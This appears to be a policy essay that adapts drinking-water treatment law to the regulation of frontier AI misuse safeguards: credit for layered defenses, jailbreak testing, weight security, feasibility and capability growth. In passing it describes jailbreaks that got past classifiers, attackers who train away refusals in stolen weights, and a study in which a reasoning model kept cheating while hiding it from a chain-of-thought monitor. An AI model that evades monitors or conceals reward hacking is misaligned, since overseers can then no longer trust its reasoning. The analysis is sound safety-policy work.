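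These safeguards protect against different people. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring all depend on the developer running the model, so they do nothing once the developer publishes the weights, while data filtering can still help. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The filtered models still lacked this knowledge after a lot of further training on such text, but they could use dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering is therefore a weaker safeguard for a model that can search the web.

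The obvious way to set the requirement is to add up credits, as water suppliers do. Suppose three of the layers each stop 90 percent of dangerous requests, and their failures are independent. The share that gets through all three is

> 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent, which would earn three logs. But like a reactor's backup pumps, the layers may share a cause of failure. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance that a single disguise defeats all three. The share becomes

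> 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percent. This is 21 times as much as before, and the three logs have shrunk to 1.7. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, since about 2 percent would still get through. Halving the chance of the shared failure would nearly halve the total.

The 2.1 percent average may be misleading. If it is the chance that a working disguise exists at all, the safeguards will most likely stop nearly everything. But if one does exist, everyone who learns it can get through every time, and people can share it online.

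A regulator should therefore be reluctant to add credits unless the layers fail for different reasons. The water rules are a modest precedent. Suppliers that don't filter must use at least two disinfectants, and each disinfectant must by itself meet the full requirement for at least one of Cryptosporidium, Giardia or viruses. For AI, account checks are a useful addition to classifiers because they aren't affected by how a request is worded. The regulator could also give credit only for tests of all the layers together, which would reveal at least some shared weaknesses.

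### How a safeguard could earn its credit

EPA's test for bag and cartridge filters is demanding. The tester runs Cryptosporidium, or a substitute that is no easier to remove, through full-size filters at the maximum flow rate. The tester measures removal when each filter is new, about half clogged, and fully clogged, and counts only the worst result. If the tester uses fewer than 20 filters, the whole product line gets the lowest filter's score. The regulation then subtracts one log as a safety margin, so a single filter that removed 99.9 percent in the test gets credit for 99 percent. Any change to the filter that could affect removal requires a new test.

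Much of this could apply to AI safeguards. An agency could use the worst result from several testing teams, subtract a safety margin, and require a new test whenever the developer changes the model or its filters.

The water rule also bars claims of perfect removal. A tester who finds no parasites coming through must assume they are present at the lowest level the test can detect. A developer faces a similar limit on what it can claim from a run of failed attacks. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the developer can rule out only a success rate above about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To support a claim of three logs, meaning a success rate of no more than 0.1 percent, about 3,000 attempts would all have to fail.

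Even 3,000 failed attempts to get past an AI safeguard wouldn't be equivalent to a filter trial, because attackers, unlike parasites, can study what they are trying to get past. A filter test can use a substitute for the real parasite only if the substitute is at least as hard to remove. By the same logic, people who test an AI safeguard should be at least as good at getting past it as real attackers, but an agency has no sure way to check that they are.

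Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers show that results depend heavily on who is attacking. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that outside testers spent thousands of hours on an early version without finding one method that worked on every test question. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a newer version, and a few participants got past every stage within about a week. An agency that had seen only the first result would have overestimated the safeguard.

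Other published defenses have done worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks usually succeeded against most of the defenses, although most developers had reported almost no successful attacks in their own tests. A rule that credited those original tests would have rewarded safeguards that hardly worked.

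It may be better to credit safeguards for the effort needed to get past them than for the share of requests they stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays testers to get past its safeguards and records how much work it takes them. The developer then uses a model of how attackers behave to estimate how many would give up, though this estimate is still mostly a guess. Measuring effort accounts for attackers who keep trying, which a percentage of blocked requests does not. If a skilled tester needs 200 hours to get past a safeguard, it will probably deter many amateurs, but a well-funded group may be willing to put in the time.

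Membrane filters are an example of a safeguard that is still checked after it has earned its credit. A membrane's credit can't exceed what a leak test can confirm. Suppliers normally run that test every day, and they must take a leaking unit out of service. A developer could likewise send disguised test requests through its live system every day. These tests would reveal if a software update had broken a classifier, but they wouldn't reveal a disguise that nobody at the company had thought of.

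### Protecting the weights

Theft of a model's weights is the clearest example of a single failure that defeats several layers of safeguards. Thieves can run the model on their own computers, with no classifiers, account checks or monitoring, and can probably train away its refusals. A treatment technique for biological misuse would therefore have to include security for the weights.

The best-known scale for this comes from RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop:

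| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organized criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The scale works a little like the microbe rules, since each level specifies what the defense has to stop. Nevo and colleagues also recommended measures for each level, such as keeping the weights on a few closely controlled systems and reducing the number of people who can access the weights.

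"Securing AI Model Weights", a 2024 RAND report, judged that level 5, its highest security level, wasn't yet possible and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. It still seems out of reach. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but it didn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. The SL5 Task Force, a group of specialists, has since worked on designs for level 5, but no developer appears to have shown publicly that it meets that level.

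A law that required level 5 in 2024 would have put every frontier developer in breach. A duty to use the best available safeguards would have required less, but a determined government could still have stolen a model from a developer that complied. The law should at least make the agency state publicly that this risk remains, as EPA does when it sets a limit above a zero goal.

Level 5 is also very hard to test. Hired hackers can try to break in, but they are less capable than a major intelligence agency with years to prepare. EPA doesn't allow filters to be tested with a substitute that is easier to remove than the parasite, and hired hackers would be a similarly weak test. At the highest levels, a regulator would have to rely mainly on inspecting the security measures, because it would learn less from test attacks.

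### Keeping the list open

A list of required safeguards can quickly become outdated. After the 1993 Cryptosporidium outbreak in Milwaukee, EPA took five years to set a goal for the parasite and another eight to finish the rule for dirtier source water. The largest suppliers then had until April 2012, 19 years after the outbreak, to provide the extra treatment. Stricter turbidity limits gave the public some protection in the meantime, but an AI law that moved this slowly would require safeguards for models that no one used anymore.

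Lists of required safeguards also encourage box-ticking. If the law requires a developer to have a classifier, a weak one is enough, and the developer's lawyers may prefer a listed safeguard that works poorly to an unlisted one that works well. The developer also has little reason to look for problems with a safeguard that already satisfies the law.

Water law partly addresses this by allowing substitutes. eCFR's *Filtration* lets a supplier use an unlisted filter technology if it shows the state, through pilot studies or other means, that the technology and disinfection together achieve the required 99.9 and 99.99 percent reductions. For Cryptosporidium, a state may also approve more or less than the standard treatment credit after a study of how the treatment performs across the full range of expected conditions. Congress also lets EPA approve an alternative to any required treatment technique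 if the alternative is shown to be "at least as efficient" in lowering the contaminant. In its six-year reviews of these rules, EPA looks for treatments that are better, or that cost less and protect people at least as well, according to EPA's *Reviewing Treatment Methods for Six-Year Review of Drinking Water Standards*.

An AI law could have a similar clause that lets a developer replace a listed safeguard by showing that another works at least as well. Companies in other dangerous industries usually make such an argument with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. For a frontier model, the developer would identify the possible routes to a catastrophe, explain what blocks each one, and give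 evidence for each claim. A developer with an unusual design could make its argument without waiting for the agency to update the list.

Safety cases can turn into box-ticking too. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe, treated the work largely as paperwork and missed serious dangers. An AI developer that wants to release a model has an even stronger reason to assume the model is safe. Somebody independent would have to look for flaws in the developer's safety case, and the developer should have to keep the listed safeguards until its case succeeds.

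The equivalence test also needs a benchmark. A water supplier's new filter has to reach 99.9 percent, but no such figure exists for AI. The agency could instead have the same testers try to defeat both the listed safeguards and the proposed alternative, and record how long they take to defeat each. The testers will get better, so the agency should repeat the comparison regularly, and the results could lead it to remove listed safeguards too.

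## Who would decide which safeguards are feasible, and at what cost?

A public regulator is probably the best choice to decide which AI safeguards are feasible. Developers know more and courts are more independent, but their weaknesses in this role are harder to fix than a regulator's. Whoever decides what is feasible also determines how strict the law is. For example, if one developer has a misuse filter that stops 99 percent of attempts but adds a quarter to the cost of running its model, its competitors may say they can't afford anything similar, and someone has to rule on that claim.

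### Five possible deciders

| Decider | What it knows | What it gains from a lax answer | What it gains from a strict answer | How others can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The most, including unpublished costs and failures | Lower costs and faster releases | A better reputation and fewer lawsuits | Barely, unless the law sets an outside standard |
| Standards body | What its members choose to share | Cheaper compliance for members | An edge for members that already comply | Comments and committee votes |
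| Regulator | What it can test or force companies to disclose | Less conflict with industry | Less blame after a disaster | Public comments, then a lawsuit |
| Licensed verifier | What it sees inside the companies it examines | Repeat business from developers | Protection from liability and from losing its license | A complaint to the regulator |
| Court | What the parties put in evidence | Little | Little | An appeal |

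California's SB 53 already leaves developers to decide which safeguards are feasible. A developer knows what its safeguards cost and which attacks get past them, but it also has a reason not to look for flaws when it is the one judging them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster.

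Standards bodies pool knowledge from several companies, and their standards can matter even when no law requires them. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, so a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology may influence a verdict. Companies therefore have a reason to help write a standard, but also to keep it easy to meet. Standards bodies can be slow. They missed the European Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing their work for the EU AI Act.

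*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the best case against a single regulator. Ball argues that regulators in technical fields tend to defer to the companies they oversee because those companies know far more. Ball also expects pressure from groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, hospitals and media companies, which might lobby for rules that make AI less useful. Congress may also underfund the regulator. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has had bipartisan support but, in Ball's view, too little money to do its job.

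A regulator can have substantial expertise, as EPA does. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) searched U.S. federal agencies for useful models for AI regulation, and EPA scored highest overall. It was in the 96th percentile for expertise, measured by the share of staff with doctorates. But EPA has been building that staff since 1970, and a new AI agency would have to compete for hires with companies that pay far more.

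Ball would instead let the government authorize several competing private bodies. Developers could choose whether to join one, and those that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition might produce better ways of judging safeguards, and private bodies might adopt new technology faster than an agency would. But developers will be tempted to choose a lenient body. Ball's proposal includes measures to keep the bodies from competing by lowering their standards. Those measures would have to work very well, because a developer that met lenient standards would also gain protection from lawsuits.

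Verifiers are better suited to checking whether developers meet the standard than to setting it. A verifier that works inside several companies can tell a regulator when a safeguard that one developer calls impossible is already in use at another. Developers might not share that information with each other directly, partly because, as Ball notes, doing so could break antitrust law.

Courts are the most independent of the five, but they see too few cases to set standards. Ball observes that most injury suits end in dismissal or settlement, and that juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. Courts are more useful for reviewing a regulator's decision. An agency has to publish a proposal, answer comments and give reasons, so a court has a record to examine, which it wouldn't have if a developer had decided in private.

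### What "feasible" means after *Loper Bright*

Judges used to give agencies considerable freedom to interpret "feasible". EPA's 1991 lead rule required treatment instead of setting a numeric limit. The statute allows this only where measuring a contaminant isn't feasible, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. NRDC said "feasible" meant physically possible at reasonable cost, and EPA didn't dispute that measuring lead was feasible in that sense. But EPA read the word to mean "capable of being accomplished in a manner consistent with the Act". It argued that a numeric limit would push water suppliers into aggressive corrosion control, which could raise levels of other contaminants.

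In *American Water Works Ass'n v. EPA*, the court accepted EPA's reading (Judge Ginsburg, 1994). It applied *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law.

The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency's view may still persuade them. The Court left earlier rulings based on *Chevron* in place, but there would be no such rulings on a new AI law.

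An agency keeps more power over facts and policy than over the meaning of a statute's words. If an AI statute required "feasible" safeguards, a judge would decide whether that word allows weighing costs against benefits. The agency would mostly decide whether a particular filter works and whether developers can afford it, and a court would normally overturn its decision only if it was arbitrary or lacked evidence. The Supreme Court also said that Congress may give an agency discretion, expressly or through flexible words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable".

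Congress left a similar decision to an agency in drinking water law, where the best methods are those that the EPA Administrator "finds" to be available. An AI law could go further by telling the agency to define "feasible" by rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* predicts that such explicit instructions would survive *Loper Bright*, but warns that a very broad grant of power could run into other constitutional limits. It adds that agencies may regulate more cautiously to avoid lawsuits, which would weaken a feasibility rule even if its text stayed the same.

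A pending case over EPA's 2024 lead rule shows what companies might argue. The rule requires water suppliers to replace lead pipes, most of them by 2037. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argues that a rule is feasible only if the whole industry can comply within its timeframe. NRDC's *Final Brief of Respondent-Intervenors* (2026) defends EPA's finding that the work is possible and affordable, and cites projected net benefits of $12 billion to $23 billion a year. If courts applied the Chamber's argument to AI, the slowest developer could delay the deadline for everyone. A drafter could prevent this by stating that a safeguard may be feasible even if some developers need to delay a model to install it.

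### When is a safeguard "available"?

The narrowest definition covers only safeguards proven in use. EPA takes roughly this approach with its field-conditions test for water treatments. A classifier that a developer already runs on live traffic would probably qualify. This definition protects companies from paying for something that doesn't work, but it doesn't require developers to get a good safeguard if none of them has one yet.

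A wider definition of "available" includes methods that work in another field. In *Tanners' Council v. Train* (1976), a case about water pollution from leather tanneries, a federal appeals court said EPA could base limits on another industry's technology if it showed that the technology existed, that tanneries could adopt it, and that it would probably achieve the required reduction. Banks and militaries often require two people to approve a sensitive action. An AI regulator could treat the same control as available for copying a model's weights, even if no AI company used it yet.

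The widest definition of "feasible" covers whatever companies could achieve if the law forced them to. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by 90 percent by the middle of the decade, although no production car could do it. Manufacturers said the deadline was impossible and got extensions, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and the standard for hydrocarbons, one of the pollutants, took full effect in 1980.

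Technology-forcing deadlines are riskier for AI than they were for cars. Carmakers could measure exhaust, so they knew when they had succeeded, but an AI developer under a deadline might produce a safeguard that does well in the required test and badly against real attackers. An AI law could require proven safeguards immediately, allow a short trial for safeguards borrowed from other fields, and use technology-forcing deadlines only where testers can tell whether a safeguard works.

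### Starting from the top

The Clean Air Act has a useful procedure for choosing among available controls. In areas that meet federal air quality standards, a large new plant needs a permit that requires the "best available control technology". EPA recommended a "top-down" method for choosing it in 1987 and set the method out in a 1990 draft manual. It has five steps:

1. List every control that might work, including controls used abroad or in similar industries.
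2. Remove those that are technically infeasible for this plant.
3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they prevent.
4. Starting with the most effective, examine the cost, energy use and environmental side effects.
5. Choose the most effective control that step 4 did not rule out.

For AI, suppose an agency wants to stop a chatbot from helping people make biological weapons. The figures below are invented.

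| Option | Share of attempts stopped | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof that the model can't help an attacker | 100% | Nobody knows how to do it |
| Refusing all questions about biology | 99.9% | The model is useless to biologists |
| Two-stage classifier | 99% | 5% more computing |
| Simple classifier | 95% | 1% more computing |
| Keyword filter | 60% | Almost nothing |

The agency would remove the mathematical proof at step 2. It would probably reject the ban on biology at step 4 and then require the two-stage classifier, unless the developer could show that 5 percent more computing was too much.

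Starting with the best option puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to explain why it shouldn't use that option. If the agency started with the keyword filter instead, it would have to justify each improvement and might run out of evidence at 95 percent.

The method still depends on an honest account of costs. In *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. EPA* (2004), Alaska had allowed a zinc mine to use a control that cut nitrogen oxides by 30 percent instead of one that cut them by 90 percent. The state said the better control would hurt the mine's competitiveness, but the operator had declined to supply the financial data to show it. EPA blocked the permit, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for EPA. An AI agency should reject a claim of financial hardship from a developer that won't disclose its finances.

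Step 1 has a loophole. EPA has traditionally avoided using this process to make an applicant build a fundamentally different plant, such as a gas plant instead of a coal plant. A developer could argue that a model without advanced biology skills is a different product, so the agency can't consider removing those skills. An AI statute should say that withholding a capability counts as a safeguard.

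### The average of five companies

The Clean Air Act uses another method for toxic air pollutants. For existing sources of pollution, EPA sets a minimum standard, or floor, based on what the best performers already achieve. It averages the best 12 percent of the sources it has data on, or the best five if the category has fewer than 30 sources. EPA can't consider cost when it sets this floor, but it can when it decides whether to set a stricter standard.

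The averaging rule works poorly in a small industry. Suppose there are only five frontier developers, and their filters stop 99, 97, 95, 90 and 60 percent of misuse attempts. The best five are all of them, so the floor is

> (99 + 97 + 95 + 90 + 60) ÷ 5 = 88.2 percent

Four of the five developers already meet the floor, which requires filters to stop 88.2 percent of attempts. That lets 11.8 percent through, compared with 1 percent for the best filter. The weakest developer's results also lower the floor it has to meet. If its filter stopped only 40 percent of attempts, the floor would fall to 84.2 percent.

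A rule based on the best performer would set the floor at 99 percent. The Clean Air Act applies this kind of rule to new sources of pollution, which must at least match the best-controlled similar source. Since developers release new models often, an AI law could treat each one as a new source.

The highest score may partly reflect luck. If five filters each stopped 95 percent of attempts on average and testers tried 100 attacks on each, the best would typically score 97 or 98 percent. The regulator should retest the top-scoring safeguard before requiring every developer to match it. It should also check that the same method would work for other developers, since a filter that screens requests on a company's own servers can't protect weights that another company has published.

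### A floor that rises

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would instead have a federal regulator set minimum standards for the safety frameworks of a handful of developers. It would cover companies that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

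In each review cycle, the regulator would decide which safeguards are feasible, drawing on developers' published commitments and research, government technical analysis, independent safety research and the combined findings of inspections. ARI rejects averaging industry custom: "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it". If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require more from all developers in the next cycle.

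Verifiers could later help check compliance, but they would have no vote on the standards. The government would always judge for itself whether a framework was adequate. To keep verifiers independent, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

The sentence about proven feasibility could mean only that the regulator may base its requirements on the best developer's safeguards instead of the average developer's, or that it may also demand safeguards nobody has demonstrated yet. The example of a developer showing stronger measures supports the first reading, but "does not cap it" sounds more like the second. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would choose between them, so a bill based on the blueprint should specify which one it intends.

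ARI also doesn't specify the length of the review cycle or list cost among the factors the regulator must consider. A court would probably still expect the regulator to consider cost. But without guidance on how much is too much, one administration could refuse to require a safeguard that added 2 percent to computing costs, and the next could require one that added 50 percent.

### Would developers hide their best safeguards?

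If every good safeguard becomes compulsory, a developer might decide not to invent one, or to keep quiet about one it has invented. Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers, for example, held back production because a good year led to a higher target the next year.

Carmakers have done something like this. In 1969 the U.S. Justice Department accused the major American manufacturers of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls. They settled the case without admitting guilt. California had already got around the industry's resistance. Its law required exhaust controls once the state had approved at least two devices, and in 1964 it approved four from independent suppliers. The carmakers had said they couldn't be ready before the 1967 models, but they then fitted their own controls to the 1966 models.

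A developer's incentive to hide a safeguard from the regulator depends on whether it already uses that safeguard. If it does, a rule requiring everyone to use it costs the developer nothing extra and removes its rivals' cost advantage, so the developer has a good reason to tell the regulator. The incentive to hide is stronger when the safeguard exists only in a research team's experiments, because disclosing it could lead to a rule that makes the developer pay to deploy it.

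Anthropic has published a lot about its misuse classifiers, but no law required developers to use them, so its publications are weak evidence of how developers would behave under a best-available rule.

As California's carmakers learned, a regulator can reduce the problem by paying universities, independent laboratories and safeguard suppliers to develop and test methods. The law could also reward inventors. The Clean Air Act lets a court order a patent holder to license a technology that others need to comply, for a reasonable royalty. Under a similar clause, an AI developer that invented a good safeguard could earn royalties when its rivals had to adopt it.

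### What a misuse filter costs

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. In 2025 tests of Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. A developer that spent $1 billion a year on running its models would spend another $237 million.

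A year later the cost had fallen sharply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens all traffic with a cheap classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1 percent, or $10 million for the same developer. If a regulator had rejected classifiers as too expensive in early 2025, its decision would have been out of date within a year, so rejections based on cost should expire quickly.

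Wrongful refusals are the second cost. The 2025 system increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, while the 2026 system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. At a billion requests a day, that would be 3.8 million additional refusals for the first system and 500,000 refusals for the second. Even a low average rate can burden a small group heavily. If 1 request in 200 is about biology, and all the refusals at the lower rate fall on those requests, the filter refuses 10 percent of them.

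These figures come from the company that built the classifiers and describe its own traffic. They don't show what the same protection would cost a developer with a smaller model or fewer engineers, so a regulator would need figures from several companies.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. A developer may need weeks to build a safeguard and have outsiders test it, and people who would have benefited from the model have to wait. The developer will probably estimate the cost from its lost sales, but these can be much larger than the loss to society, because a customer may buy the same model six weeks later or a similar one from a competitor.

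A developer's competitive losses should count even less when the rule also covers its competitors. A developer may fall behind if it alone adds a six-week test, but not if its competitors must add the same test. There is a stronger case for counting losses to companies outside the law's reach, such as foreign ones, but even these matter to the public mainly if customers move to a less safe model or the country loses an important capability. A statute should require the agency to count those effects and exclude sales that only move between covered companies.

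### Two exceptions in the water statute

EPA may set a weaker limit when the benefits of a stricter one don't justify its cost, or when the treatment would create new risks. These two exceptions would affect AI law differently. Under the cost exception, EPA may choose the limit that reduces health risks the most at a cost the benefits justify.

EPA used this exception for arsenic in 2001. The health goal was zero and the feasible level was 3 micrograms per liter, but EPA set the limit at 10. It estimated that a limit of 3 would cost roughly $700 million to $790 million a year and bring $210 million to $490 million in benefits it could put in dollars. At 10, both estimates were below about $210 million and much closer together.

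For AI, the effect of this exception would depend almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage. The 2025 classifier, at $237 million a year, would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of that catastrophe by about 1 in 4,200. The 2026 version, at $10 million a year, would need a reduction of only 1 in 100,000. Nobody can show whether either classifier achieves the reduction it needs. If the agency had to prove that benefits justified costs, the exception could block almost any expensive safeguard. The better design would require the feasible safeguard unless good evidence showed that its benefits were too small.

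Congress also restricted the kind of exception EPA made for arsenic. EPA can't use it if the benefits to customers of large water systems, and of other systems unlikely to get special relief, justify those systems' costs. Small systems' high costs therefore can't weaken the limit for everyone. An AI law should copy this restriction, so that an agency can't relax a rule for the richest developers because it would be hard on a start-up.

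The other exception covers treatments that create new risks, as the corrosion chemicals did in the 1994 lead case. EPA must then minimize the overall health risk.

AI safeguards can interfere with each other too. Many reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model not to write about cheating on its tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer revealed it. A rule requiring such training would have weakened the monitor. Monitoring users can also create a store of private conversations that hackers would like to steal, and a strict cybersecurity filter may block requests from people defending their own systems.

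This exception would be more useful than the cost-benefit one, because testers can often compare two safeguards without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But developers could abuse it by naming a speculative side effect for every safeguard they disliked. The statute should require evidence of the side effect, and the agency should first look for a way to keep both protections. For example, a developer could keep monitoring conversations but store the logs for a shorter time.

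### Is feasibility the right test at all?

The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner think regulators should stop basing rules on feasibility. In *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010), they describe agencies that tighten a rule until going further would close many plants or threaten an industry. They object that this test has little to do with how much good the rule does. A profitable industry may have to spend heavily to remove a small danger, while a struggling one can leave a large danger in place. They prefer cost-benefit analysis that includes the harm to workers who lose their jobs.

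Suppose an AI developer close to bankruptcy could prevent $500 million in expected harm by spending $50 million it doesn't have. A rule based on what each company can afford would excuse the developer. The problem is worse in an industry where companies with billions in revenue may still lose money, because a test based on profit could excuse nearly every developer.

David Driesen's reply, *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011), defends feasibility partly on grounds of fairness. Pollution can kill or seriously injure a few people, whereas companies can usually spread the cost of preventing it over many customers and shareholders. On this view, Congress may reasonably require all the protection an industry can provide but stop short of widespread closures, because these also concentrate harm on a few people. Driesen also argues that cost-benefit analysis often gives no clear answer because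 agencies can't quantify many of the benefits.

Driesen's point about missing figures is especially strong for AI, because nobody can reliably estimate how many catastrophes a classifier would prevent. The fairness argument fits AI less well, because a catastrophe could harm people everywhere, including the customers who would have paid for the safeguard.

Masur and Posner are right about the struggling developer, though, because a company near bankruptcy can have a model as dangerous as anyone's. Water law avoids part of this problem by judging affordability from the finances of large water systems. An AI law could do the same, without the relief Congress gave small towns. A developer that couldn't afford the safeguards its largest competitors use would then have to raise the money or wait to release its frontier model.

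## Does growing AI capability defeat a rule tied to the best available safeguards?

Even if every developer complies with a rule tied to the best available safeguards, the risk to the public will rise if models become dangerous faster than safeguards improve. No study has measured which is happening faster. The rule would still have some value, because several AI accidents in 2026 happened after developers or testers had failed to use known precautions.

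### Two numbers that both move

A simple formula for residual risk is

> residual risk = potential harm × missed share

Potential harm is the damage the model would do in a year without safeguards, through misuse or by acting on its own. The missed share is the fraction of dangerous attempts that get past the safeguards. If a model could do $10 billion of harm a year without safeguards, and its safeguards miss 1 percent of attempts, the residual risk is $100 million a year.

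PFOA stays as toxic as it was, so better water treatment lowers the risk. With AI, both numbers change. Suppose that potential harm doubles every year and the missed share halves every two years:

| Year | Potential harm | Missed share | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 1% | $100 million |
| 2 | $40 billion | 0.5% | $200 million |
| 4 | $160 billion | 0.25% | $400 million |
| 6 | $640 billion | 0.125% | $800 million |

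The risk doubles every two years even though the safeguards keep improving and every developer uses the best ones. An agency that tracked only the safeguards' test scores would report progress for all six years.

In general, if potential harm doubles every D years and the missed share halves every S years, then after t years the residual risk has changed by a factor of

> 2^(t/D − t/S)

The risk falls only if the time the missed share takes to halve (S) is shorter than the time potential harm takes to double (D).

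That condition is hard to meet if potential harm grows quickly. If potential harm doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year. A filter that missed 1 percent of attempts would have to miss less than 0.125 percent a year later, and less than 0.016 percent the year after that. Water engineers measure treatment in logs, or factors of ten, and in those units the developer would need to add about 0.9 logs every year. The developer would also need more testing, because supporting a miss rate of 0.016 percent would take about 19,000 test attacks with no successes, compared with 3,000 for 0.1 percent.

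The formula probably understates the risk because it leaves out two things. Skilled attackers are more likely to get through, so a filter that misses 1 percent of attempts may let through much more than 1 percent of the harm. The two numbers are also linked, because a more capable model may be better at evading its developer's monitoring.

### How fast capability is growing

METR's time horizon is a common measure of AI progress. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80 percent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calculated from METR's data that this horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. It published the figure in AISI's *How fast is autonomous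 AI cyber capability advancing?*

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

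The meaning of a doubling in time horizon is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

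Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of task models could handle at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. METR agrees that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

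AISI's own tests measure hacking, which is closer to something a regulator would worry about. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI didn't know whether this was a new trend, partly because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

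In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

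The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was defending the network, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

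These figures don't measure potential harm. A model that can finish a 16-hour task isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that can finish an 8-hour task. The harm depends on the task, who wants it done, and how well the target is protected. If companies fixed security holes within hours, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises, the same model could do less damage.

Harm may also grow in jumps while task length grows smoothly. If an attack needs ten steps, a model that can do only nine may be useless to the attacker, while a slightly better model may be enough. The success rate on Zero Energy went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. A regulator who assumed that harm doubles steadily could greatly overestimate the danger for a while and then suddenly underestimate it.

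AI progress may be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR credited most of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

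### Whether safeguards are keeping up

No study measures how fast potential harm grows relative to how fast safeguards improve. Findings on safeguards are also harder to compare with one another than findings on capability, because researchers use different attackers and tests.

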